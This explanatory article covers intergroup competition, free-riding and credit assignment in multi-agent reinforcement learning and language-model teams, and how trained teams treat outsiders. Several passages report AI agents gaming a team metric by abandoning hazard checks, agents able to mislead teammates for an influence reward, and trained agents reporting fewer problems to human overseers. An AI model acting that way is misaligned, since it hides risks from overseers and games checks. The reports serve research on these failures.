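Rivalry may make team members work harder for each other, which gives designers a practical reason to be interested in it. In 1994, Bornstein and Ben-Yossef compared the intergroup game with an equivalent dilemma inside a single group. In Dengler and Mahl's summary, people were almost twice as willing to cooperate when they faced a rival group. Weisel and Zultan found that the effect depends on people seeing the threat as aimed at the group. People were less likely to cooperate when the same threat seemed to fall on each member separately.

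The extra effort doesn't seem to require a victim, though. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, put people into groups of ten and gave each person 30 cents. The experimenters doubled whatever people contributed and divided it equally among the group. They then offered some groups a prize for contributing enough:

| What the group had to beat to win the prize | Share contributed, first study | Share contributed, second study |
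|---|---|---|
| No prize | 52% | 54% |
| A rival group, which then lost the prize | 65% | 72% |
| An earlier group's total, at no cost to that group | 70% | 75% |
| A random target | not tested | 71% |

The differences between the kinds of prize were small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was the same when the prize was symbolic. *Everyone Is a Winner* (Reuben and Tyran, 2008) also found that competition increased cooperation when every group could win.

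Jordan and colleagues argue that a target makes contributing more worthwhile for the individual, because one person's contribution might be the one that gets the group there. That can't explain the result in Bornstein's game, which has no target and gives every contribution a fixed return. But a wish to harm the other group doesn't seem to motivate people there either. In Weisel and Böhm's experiments, 58% of football fans contributed when helping their group necessarily hurt the other, compared with 83% when they had a choice of pools. Among the students, the figures were 36% and 68%.

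Cacault and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. Players who could harm another group gave up 21% more of their money than players who couldn't, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Part of the increase went to pure destruction, and the amount that helped their own group wasn't significantly higher over the whole game. That amount did hold up better in the later rounds, when cooperation usually collapses. With people, a target to beat therefore seems to achieve most of what a rival does, without giving anyone a reason to do harm.

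### A three-option test for trained agents

The same designs can test artificial agents. A tester lets the agent choose among a harmless action that helps its team, a harmful action that helps the team just as much, and a harmful action that reduces the team's reward. The third action should do much more damage than the second, or even a hostile agent will have no reason to choose it. In this example, w is the weight given to the outsider's reward, as inferred from the agent's behaviour, and the best choices are in bold.

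| Action | Team | Outsider | Value if w = −1 | Value if w = −0.2 | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless help | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** | **3** |
| Harmful help | +3 | −3 | 6 | **3.6** | **3** | 2.4 |
| Costly harm | −1 | −15 | **14** | 2 | −1 | −4 |

Costly harm is the best choice only if w is below −⅓. An agent with a weight between −⅓ and 0 chooses harmful help. An indifferent agent gains equally from both kinds of help and may choose between them out of a habit from training, such as going to the nearer object.

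The tester can break the tie by changing the rewards slightly. If harmless help earns the team 3.1, an indifferent agent should choose it every time, and an agent that still chooses harmful help is giving up reward to hurt the outsider. If harmful help earns 3.1 instead, the indifferent agent should switch to it. Running both versions distinguishes an agent that harms the outsider to gain reward from one that does so even when it loses reward.

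The test needs controls. The outsider should be unable to respond, so that harm can't work as a deterrent. The tester should also swap the positions of the actions and check that the agent understands them. In studies of people, experimenters check understanding with comprehension questions. With an agent, the tester can remove the outsider and see whether the agent still picks the action that gives its team the largest reward.

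Without such a check, a tester could mistake poor learning for hostility. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, agents could fire a beam that lost them 1 point and took 50 from whoever it hit. Selfish agents fired it so often early in training that their returns were negative, and then they learned to stop. They got no reward for other agents' losses, so the early attacks were a by-product of trial and error.

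If all three actions are available throughout training, an agent with a shared team reward will learn to avoid harm that reduces that reward, and the test will only confirm that training worked. The test is more informative if the agent trains in contests where helping the team always hurts a rival, so that training can't remove spite, and is offered the harmless alternative afterwards. The agent should first learn what the harmless action is worth in a task with no outsiders. Otherwise, it might stick with the harmful action only because that action is familiar.

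### Why the human figures don't carry over

The human results show that the method works, but we can't use them to predict what agents trained on a reward formula would choose, because people bring preferences to the laboratory that aren't in the rules of the game. Most of Halevy and colleagues' players avoided the harmful pool although they earned nothing by doing so, presumably because they cared about the other group or thought it wrong to hurt people for no reason. A shared team reward includes neither motive, nor the spite that some people showed. An agent trained on it might use the harmful pool half the time, or always, without being hostile.

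People also distinguish between harming others and failing to help them. When the rivalry was fierce, football fans were much more willing to deny each member of a rival group €20, but no more willing to take €20 from each of them. In the weight formula, both choices change the player's total by the same amount, 60w, so an agent that had learned a single weight exactly would treat them alike. Language models, which researchers have given similar point-splitting choices, may still distinguish the two because they learn from human writing before any training on reward.

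## Why do agents with a shared reward leave the work to teammates?

An agent may leave work to its teammates because it benefits from idling, or because training hasn't taught it that working would increase its own reward. The first case is strategic free-riding, which arises when an agent shares in what the team produces but bears the full burden of its own effort. The second is called laziness, although a lazy agent gains nothing by idling. An observer may not be able to tell the two apart. Pooling rewards removes the incentive to free-ride but makes laziness more likely, because a pooled reward carries less information about what each agent did.

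### Free-riding when agents bear their own costs

Suppose four agents each choose an effort e. Each unit of effort adds 4 to the team's output, and an effort of e subtracts e²/2 from the agent's own gain. The team does best when everyone chooses 4, since further effort would subtract more than it adds. Each agent then adds 16 and loses 8, so the four gain 32 altogether. But if they split the output equally, each agent receives only a quarter of what it adds, so it stops at an effort of 1 and the team's total gain falls to 14.

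Unequal shares don't solve the problem. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström proved that when team members bear their own costs, can't observe each other's effort, and always divide up the team's whole output, no way of dividing it makes efficient effort everyone's best choice. An agent will choose the efficient effort only if it receives the full value of each extra unit it produces, so four agents would together have to receive four units for every one produced.

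The team can prevent slacking by committing to throw away its output if the total misses a target. If each member gets 16 when total output reaches 64, and nothing when it falls short, anyone who slacks loses 16 and saves at most 8 in effort. Jordan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the effect of a target on people's contributions.

The problem is easier to solve in a simulator, where costs are numbers that the designer can pool along with the output. An employer can't spread one worker's tiredness over the others. With the costs pooled, each agent learns from the team's output minus everybody's costs, and its best effort is 4 whether the designer uses the sum or the mean. Under a fully shared reward, an agent can gain from free-riding only if some cost stays private.

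Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how language models respond when costs do stay private. An agent could earn 0.35 points by answering its own question, or pay a fee to uncover a hazard in another agent's case. Uncovering the hazard earned the two agents 1 point between them, and Malenfant varied how they split it. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gave up 0.45 points, counting the 0.35 it could have earned, so it came out ahead only if its share was above 45%.

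GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when paying would leave it 0.05 better off and never when it would leave it 0.05 worse off. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3% of the cases where this lowered its own payoff, and Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Fable 5 was less generous when it played the full game without scripted partners. It checked for hazards in 55.6% of cases when checking was free, and never when the fee was 0.40.

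Sharing the reward can remove this kind of free-riding. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four small language models a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four in order. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, sending a number helped only the other agents. Agents increasingly read their messages before sending anything, many stopped sending, and teams succeeded 13% of the time. With one reward for the whole team, most teams settled on a single broadcast from each agent, and the success rate reached 93%.

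The shared reward made little difference in a second task, where agents searched a maze and any of them could find the exit alone. Reports from teammates helped each agent earn its own reward in the maze, so the agents had no conflict. Jha and colleagues trained only once under each condition, but the gap in the number task is large.

### How teammates drown out an agent's effect

Suppose an agent's work adds 1 to a fully shared team total, while each teammate's contribution varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 2. In a team of N, the teammates' combined contribution has a standard deviation of 2√(N − 1). To learn that working is better than idling, the agent has to compare the average total over many runs of working with the average over many runs of idling. The table shows how many runs of each are needed for the expected difference to be twice its standard error,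 a common threshold for telling an effect from chance.

| Team size | Standard deviation of teammates' total | Runs needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 128 |
| 17 | 8 | 512 |
| 101 | 20 | 3,200 |

Using the team's mean instead of its sum doesn't help, because it shrinks the agent's effect and the noise by the same factor.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give a general form of this for policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when a high reward follows it. The variance of an agent's learning signal is roughly

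σ²(self) + (N − 1) σ²(others)

so the second term dominates in a large team. An agent's own decisions can obscure one another too. *Critical-State RL* (2026) shows that crediting one total to K independent decisions divides the ratio of signal to noise by √K, which means that learning takes about K times as many samples.

Noise slows learning, but it doesn't explain why an agent would settle on doing nothing. In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues described one way this happens. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's clumsy first attempts interfere with the first agent and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to stay out of the way.

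### Comparing the result with what would have happened

The main remedies date from before language-model teams. Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward, from 2001, subtracts the result the team would have had without the agent:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

Agent i's difference reward is G − G₋ᵢ, where G is the team's result and G₋ᵢ is the result with agent i removed or replaced by a default action. Suppose an agent idles in a run where its teammates earn 40, then works and adds 1 in a run where they earn 25. The shared reward is 40 for idling and 26 for working, so training pushes the agent towards idling. The difference rewards are 0 for idling and 1 for working, so they push it towards working.

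Since G₋ᵢ is the same whatever agent i does, a change in behaviour that raises the team's result by 1 also raises the agent's difference reward by 1. The subtraction therefore removes noise without changing which action is best. It removes all the noise in this example only because the team's result is the sum of the agents' contributions. When the contributions affect each other, some noise remains, and Yang and Liu argue that it still grows with the size of the team. The designer also needs a simulator or a formula to calculate G₋ᵢ.

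The counterfactual baseline that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018 replaces the simulator with a critic, a learned model that predicts the team's result from everyone's actions. The baseline is the average prediction over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to take each one, with the teammates' actions held fixed. Suppose the critic predicts 26 if the agent works and 25 if it idles, and the agent currently works 20% of the time. The baseline is 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 25 = 25.2. The credit for working is 26 − 25.2 = 0.8 and the credit for idling is 25 − 25.2 = −0.2, so the agent learns to work more often. The credit will be wrong if the critic's predictions are wrong.

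### Splitting the team's value among its members

Value decomposition, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced for deep learning in 2017, gives each agent its own function for scoring its actions. Training adjusts the functions together so that their sum predicts the team's reward. Each agent can then pick its highest-scoring action without knowing what the others will do. QMIX, from 2018, replaces the sum with a more flexible combination that never falls when one agent's score rises.

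These methods can fail when an agent's best action depends on its teammates. Suppose two agents earn 8 if both lift a load, lose 12 if only one lifts, and get 0 if neither does. If each lifts in 20% of training runs, lifting earns 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 12 = −8 on average, while standing still earns −2.4. With a simple sum, both agents learn to stand still, although lifting together would earn 8.

The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory, handles such interactions by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble. If v(S) is the value of a group S, then agent i in a team of n receives

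φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes this rule for language-model teams. It describes a team with a planner that suggests steps, a database agent that fetches data and an analyst that interprets it. Suppose the full team scores 12, and the database agent scores 3 alone, 6 with the planner and 9 with the analyst. Without the database agent, the score is always 0.

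| Order of joining | Planner adds | Database agent adds | Analyst adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, database agent, analyst | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Planner, analyst, database agent | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Database agent, planner, analyst | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Database agent, analyst, planner | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Analyst, planner, database agent | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Analyst, database agent, planner | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **1.5** | **7.5** | **3** |
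| Difference reward | 3 | 12 | 6 |

The Shapley values add up to the team's score of 12, while the difference rewards add up to 21. Yang and colleagues see it as an advantage that Shapley values share out exactly the credit the team earned. But calculating them requires the value of every possible group, and a team of ten has 1,024 of them.

A fair division can also be a poor training signal. Suppose the analyst picks up a habit that lets it score 6 alone but lowers the full team's score from 12 to 11, and the scores of all other groups stay the same. Its Shapley value rises from 3 to about 4.7, because a third of the weight is on its score alone. Its difference reward falls from 6 to 5, which correctly discourages the habit. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) makes the general point that, if the designer measures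 contributions by deleting agents, only the comparison between the full team and the team without one agent is sure to train that agent towards the team's goal.

### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Few methods for assigning credit have been built for teams of language models. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counted 56 credit assignment methods for training language models up to July 2026, and only 4 were for several agents.

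Even in a team of two, one agent can leave the work to the other. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and another carries out the steps. Both received the same reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often left its replies blank or copied the planner. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its messages from the model and checked how much the prediction of the next message changed. The second agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. The team's score on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it.

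In this case, where noise from a large team can't be the cause, Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a training formula that divides each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns. Each turn in a successful two-turn conversation gets half the signal, while each turn in a successful five-turn one gets a fifth. Training therefore reinforces turns in short conversations more strongly, including the blank replies that tend to make conversations short. They say the formula also favours short conversations after a failure, but dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty on each turn larger, so their explanation works best when most attempts succeed.

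They removed the division, added a reward for influencing the next message, and trained the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks for two sizes of model.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, same reward for every turn (ReMA) | 52.0% | 57.2% |
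| Two agents, all three changes | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Each change seems to have helped. On one set of competition problems, the smaller model scored 62.5% with all three changes, 55.0% with the division put back, 52.5% without the influence reward and 57.5% without training to restart. However, an agent can also earn the influence reward by misleading a teammate, and only the reward for the final answer discourages this.

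A team's score can also rise while its members stop doing the work. Malenfant automatically optimised the prompts for a model called Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents checking for hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimised prompts relied on a pattern in the game, in which the option that looked best was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% under one new arrangement and to zero under another.

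### What did each message contribute?

When agents communicate only in writing, it is easier to find out what would have happened if one of them had sent a different message. If the record contains everything that later agents read, a trainer can go back to any point, replace one message and run the rest again. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this in *The Trace Is the State*. Suppose one version of a message leads to a correct answer in three of four continuations and another in one of four. Their averages are 0.75 and 0.25. Each version's credit is its own average minus the other's, so the first gets 0.5 and the second gets −0.5.

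With four continuations per message, this method's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on sixteen fresh continuations. For a critic trained on the same data, the correlation was 0.29. When Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team this way, it scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a team that gave every message in a run the same credit. The gain was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, where all the methods scored above 92%. In a separate test that allowed longer answers, the method raised the original model's average score across four benchmarks by 2.26 points, while training with a critic raised it by 1.17.

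It was harder to assign credit to individual agents in longer chains. When different opening messages were ranked separately using each half of the continuations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in a two-agent chain but only 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The correlation fell partly because the noise roughly doubled, but mainly because the choice of opening message made almost no difference to the final answer in the longer chain.

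It takes less computation to delete an agent's work and see whether the answer changes. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls its credit Shapley-based, but it compares the result with and without each worker, as a difference reward does. The planner's credit is based on the average positive contribution of its workers. A team trained with these credits added to a shared reward averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, while the strongest rival team, trained without them, averaged 30.81. On one benchmark, crediting only the planner or only the workers raised the score from 47.0 to at most 48.0, while crediting both raised it to 50.8.

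Training with these credits reduced the share of calls to workers that made the team's answer worse, from 5.48% to 4.40%, and raised the share that improved it, from 11.03% to 12.96%. More than 80% of calls still made no difference. The paper describes the calls that worsened the answer as harmful, but it measures only harm to the team's own answer.

Individual credit can bring back competition if it rewards something other than an agent's contribution to the team. Ben-Gal and Tong consider a system that picks one of two agents' answers, choosing the first agent's 80% of the time. If both answers are correct, the first agent adds nothing, since the system would have succeeded without it. Yet a rule that rewards only the chosen agent gives the first agent 0.8 on average, so it learns to get itself chosen at the other's expense. Crediting each agent by how much the result would change without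 it avoids this. In a test with nine agents, this method led to faster learning than a shared reward, but the researchers found no clear difference with three agents.

### Can a team learn without individual credit?

Individual credit isn't always necessary. Jha and colleagues trained their teams to 93% without it, by comparing eight attempts at the same problem and reinforcing everything the more successful teams did. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a much larger model to work as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and gave every agent the same credit. During training, the average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

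The trainers encouraged some of this teamwork separately, by penalising the chief executive for hiring fewer specialists than allowed. The benefit of having a team was also modest. A full team beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16, but letting the single agent think for longer recovered about four fifths of that gain. The team's main advantage was that it finished in about a third of the time.

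Large batches of data can evidently average out much of the noise. Designers can also strengthen an agent's signal by mixing some of its own reward back in, as Radke and colleagues did in Clean Up, but this brings back some of the incentive to free-ride.

### What better credit means for outsiders

Credit methods help a team learn to raise its reward, but they don't change whose interests the reward includes. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output doesn't change the average direction of learning. An outsider with no weight in the team's summed reward therefore has no weight in the difference reward either.

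Better credit can teach an agent to harm outsiders when noise would otherwise have hidden the team's gain from doing so. The costly raid gains the team 1 and leaves an outsider 10 worse off. In the noisy team of 101 agents described above, the raider would need about 3,200 runs with the raid and 3,200 without it to detect the team's gain. With a difference reward, it receives +1 every time it raids. A difference reward would just as quickly teach it to avoid the provocative raid, where retaliation leaves the team 1 worse off.

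Agents may also become less helpful towards outsiders if the team isn't rewarded for helping them. Zarov and colleagues' agents almost always refused to take harmful actions throughout training, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to human overseers. The researchers suspect this is because training never rewarded such reports, but they haven't tested that explanation.

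If the designer adds the outsider's reward to the sum at full weight, the difference reward for the harmful raid changes from +1 to −9. The raider then learns to leave the outsider alone as quickly as it would otherwise have learned to attack. In road traffic, the same calculation penalizes each car for the delay it causes every other driver.

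## How do trained teams treat other teams?

Trained teams attack other teams when attacking helps them win. It is harder to tell whether they would attack for other reasons, because the best-known experiments used games that one side had to lose. In later games, where alliances formed during play or everyone could do well, agents shut out some outsiders but helped others, even when helping lowered their own team's reward.

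### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents at DeepMind to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each of two teams has a flag, and a player scores by carrying the other team's flag home while their own team's flag is at its base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag an opponent, who then drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base after a delay.

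When an agent gets only a win or loss after thousands of actions, it can learn little about which of them helped. Each agent learned instead from an internal reward that put a weight on each of 13 events in the game. The researchers trained 30 agents together, with changing teammates and opponents, and regularly replaced weak agents with mutated copies of better ones. The mutations also changed the weights, so weights that led to more wins tended to spread. Early in training, the agents had a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when opponents captured a flag both doubled.

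The agents learned to wait inside the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a tactic human players also use. A pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a pair of people. Two professional games testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and won only 25% of their games.

The growing reward for tagging shows how an opponent's setback can become a stand-in for winning. The weight on tagging grew because the designers kept the agents that won, not because they chose it. An agent with this reward gains from a tag even when the tag doesn't help the score, which could make it hostile in a game where tagging is useless. In Capture the Flag, though, a tag usually removes a defender or saves a flag, so the matches can't show whether an agent would give up a win to tag someone.

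### OpenAI Five's team spirit

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play it, mostly by having the system play against its own latest version. The system lost both its games against professionals at a tournament in August 2018, then beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. A few days later, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

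Winning was the goal, but the heroes also earned rewards for smaller things such as collecting gold and damaging buildings. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting called team spirit, τ, that controlled how much of these rewards the heroes shared. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's five heroes earn ρ̄ on average, the hero learns from

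rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

When team spirit (τ) is 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and when it is 1, all five receive the team's mean. The researchers raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 during training, though an earlier post by OpenAI (2018) gives the range as 0 to 1. They started low because a hero learns basic fighting skills more easily when its reward depends mainly on its own actions. In short tests, heroes with τ at 0 learned fastest at first, but those with τ at 0.5 soon overtook them. A second training run reached the same level of skill with τ at 0.8.

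The formula doesn't include the enemy team, but Berner and colleagues also subtracted that team's average reward from every hero's reward, which gives each of the five enemies a weight of −0.2. The table shows the weights when this is combined with team spirit. The last column shows how much the enemies must lose in total to make up for a loss of 1 to the hero itself.

| Team spirit | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate | Weight on each enemy | Enemy loss that offsets a loss of 1 |
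|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

Until team spirit reached 1, a hero gained more from an enemy's loss than from an equal gain to a teammate. Raising team spirit also made heroes more willing to take a loss to hurt an enemy, because it lowered the weight on their own reward and left the enemies' weights unchanged.

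OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's reward from each team's own to stop the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". Without the subtraction, two teams could both earn a large reward by peacefully collecting gold, although only one of them could win the match.

Other parts of the reward also encouraged heroes to hurt the enemy. A hero lost 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, but it gained much more from the gold and experience it received for the kill. The dead hero lost 1 point, which added 0.2 to the reward of everyone on the killer's team. A hero also earned 0.15 for a "deny", the Dota 2 term for killing a unit on one's own side so that the enemy gains less from it.

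OpenAI Five learned to ambush enemy heroes who had moved too far forward. It gathered its own heroes to destroy towers before the enemy could organise a defence. It also repeatedly gave up its own safest part of the map to control the enemy's safest part.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, every hider gets +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite.

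At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to use ramps to jump in. About 10 million games later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there during the preparation time. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building. Teammates divided this work. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a hider working alone, and teams of three locked 36% more.

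Locking away a ramp is harm for gain, even though it only takes a tool away from the seekers, because the hiders earn more when the seekers can't get into the shelter.

### Why these attacks don't prove hostility

In all three games, one team's win was the other's loss. In such a game, an agent that is hostile to the other team has the same best strategy as one that is indifferent to it, so either would learn to set the ambushes and lock the ramps.

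OpenAI Five's training reward was hostile by design, but heroes evidently don't need a separate reward for hurting enemies to learn to fight them. Berner and colleagues trained a smaller version only on winning and losing, with no reward for kills or gold. It learned more slowly, but it consistently beat a scripted opponent and coordinated its fights late in the game.

Some behaviour by trained teams can look like a grudge. In the first game against the world champions, OpenAI Five's heroes were about to destroy a tower when a few of the human team's heroes arrived to save it. Most of OpenAI Five's heroes left the tower to chase them. The chase may have been a sensible way to win, since a kill brings gold and leaves the enemy with fewer defenders, but it could also mean that the system preferred hurting opponents to winning.

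Some researchers then turned to games without two fixed sides. Bowen Baker, who had helped start the hide-and-seek project, argued in 2020 that people often have to decide whom to cooperate with, and that agents that had experienced only cooperation in training might behave unpredictably when someone betrayed them. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind generated 1,000 random two-player games for *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) and found that very few were close to constant-sum.

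### Two against one

In Baker's experiments with changing, uncertain reward weights, the program divided the agents into random groups at the start of each episode. No agent put any weight on the rewards of agents outside its group. Baker then tested the agents without reward sharing, so each played only for its own reward.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way cooperated with each other but retaliated against a partner that always defected. Agents trained with equal sharing and no uncertainty, as in most team games, never learned to retaliate. In a three-player version, an agent could watch the others before its own turn. It usually cooperated with a player it had seen cooperating, and usually defected against one it had seen defecting, even though that player had never defected against it.

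A game called Prisoner's Buddy tested whether agents could form lasting pairs. In each round, five agents each choose one other agent or nobody. Two agents who choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Agents trained on their own rewards formed no pairs and earned nothing. Baker's agents formed pairs that often lasted almost the whole episode. Every round leaves out at least one of the five, but a left-out agent loses nothing if it chooses nobody, so the pairs were excluding other agents rather than attacking them.

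In Oasis, three agents have to eat to stay alive, but there is only enough food for two, so an agent excluded by the others could die. They can attack each other, and a dead agent returns at the edge of the area after 100 steps. Each agent gets 1 point for every step it survives and a large penalty for dying.

Selfish agents fought without forming alliances, and each suffered about a third of the deaths. When Baker trained agents with random sharing and high uncertainty, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on one agent. The other two had formed an alliance and kept it away from most of the food. Total deaths fell and the average reward rose, but the average doesn't show what happened to the excluded agent. If it suffered 90% of the deaths, it died more often than a selfish agent did unless total deaths fell by at least about 63%.

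The rules didn't determine which agent would be excluded. During the test, each agent put zero weight on both of the others, so the allies had no more reason to care about each other than about the agent they attacked. They spared each other because having an ally helped them survive, and they attacked the third agent because there wasn't enough food for it, which makes this a case of harm for gain. Adding enough food for three would test whether hostility also played a part, since an agent that attacks only to secure food would then have no reason to continue.

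Baker also trained two agents as a fixed team against the third. The team controlled the food consistently and earned more than agents that had to find their own allies. Agents with a shared reward therefore excluded the outsider more reliably than agents that had to form an alliance.

All the weights in these experiments were zero or positive. Baker later added negative weights during training and reports that agents then learned to track reputations much more reliably. Practice with hostile partners may help an agent recognise whom it can trust, although Baker's brief report doesn't include figures on how such agents treated harmless strangers.

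### Alliances without shared rewards

Hughes and colleagues studied how alliances form when every agent learns only from its own reward. Two players may do better by allying against a third, but each may be tempted to break the agreement or afraid that the other will. The researchers call this an alliance dilemma, and they found one in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games with a fixed total payoff.

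One study trained agents on a three-player game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips. On each turn, a player must give one of their own chips to another player or throw it away. When everybody has run out of their own chips, whoever has received the most wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. If everyone throws their chips away, each gets ⅓. If two players give their chips to each other instead, they get ½ each and the third gets nothing.

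Ordinary learning agents threw all their chips away. Each would have gained from a partner's gift but had no reason to return it. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give chips, and the two shut out the third agent.

The researchers then let agents sign contracts. On each turn, an agent could propose what it and a chosen partner should do, and the contract became binding if the partner proposed the same thing. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they consistently shared the prize and left the third with nothing. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair and their rewards fluctuated.

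In another version, an agent could break a contract but lost a point for doing so. At first the agents signed contracts to throw chips away, but they later learned to promise each other gifts. They gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because partners sometimes broke their promises.

The victims in the first contract experiment were the agents that couldn't make a credible promise. They lost their share of the prize, although nobody took any chips from them. This doesn't show that the allies were hostile either, because joining the alliance raised each ally's share from ⅓ to ½. An agent that valued each other player's share at w times its own would gain (1 − w)/6 by joining. That gain is positive for any w below 1, so even a fairly kind agent with w = 0.9 would join.

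### Teams that don't have to compete

In games where every team can do well, leaving other teams out of the reward doesn't necessarily make agents treat them badly. Radke and colleagues tested this by varying an agent's credo, which is how much weight it gives to its own reward, its team's mean reward and the mean reward of all agents. These weights, called self-focus, team-focus and system-focus, add up to 1. An agent with a team-focus of 1 learns from an ordinary shared team reward.

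The researchers put 25 agents into five teams of five and had them play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. An agent that cooperates loses c, and its partner gains b. Each agent knows its partner's team but not its partner's identity. The chance of meeting a teammate is v.

In a companion study, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, worked out when a purely team-focused agent should cooperate if it doesn't know its partner's team. They averaged the rewards of whichever members of the agent's team were in the pair. If the partner is a teammate, cooperating raises that average by (b − c)/2. If the partner is an outsider, the benefit leaves the team and the agent loses c. Cooperating therefore pays when

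v(b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − v)c

Multiplying by 2 and collecting the terms with v gives v(b + c) ≥ 2c, so the condition is

v ≥ 2c/(b + c)

The credo study kept b at 5 and tried three values each of c and v:

| Cost c | Smallest v at which cooperating pays | v = 0.06 | v = 0.2 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | defect | defect | cooperate |
| 2 | 0.57 | defect | defect | defect |
| 3 | 0.75 | defect | defect | defect |

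Defection was the more rewarding choice in eight of the nine settings, yet purely team-focused agents learned to cooperate in five. With a cost of c = 1 and v = 0.2, they soon cooperated with their teammates, and almost all of them cooperated with outsiders too. When the cost was 1, agents with a self-focus of 0.2 also cooperated.

However, the condition doesn't describe the agents' choice in training, because they knew their partner's team before they acted. A team-focused agent that knows this does best by cooperating with every teammate and defecting on every outsider, whatever v is. This explains why the agents cooperated with teammates, but not why they cooperated with outsiders, which lowered the team's reward in all nine settings.

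The derivation also averages rewards over the pair, while the experiment averaged them over all five team members. When rewards are averaged over five, cooperating with a teammate earns (b − c)/5 and cooperating with an outsider loses c/5. The condition for an agent that doesn't know its partner's team then becomes v ≥ c/b. By this condition, defection was better in six settings, cooperation was better in two, and they were equally good when c was 1 and v was 0.2.

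### Why did they cooperate with outsiders?

Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing rewards made the rewards less variable, and that successful cooperation with teammates strongly encouraged agents to cooperate in general. Alternatively, agents may have barely detected the gain from defecting on outsiders. When c is 1, defecting on an outsider raises the team's mean reward by only 0.2, which the constant changes in teammates' results could easily obscure.

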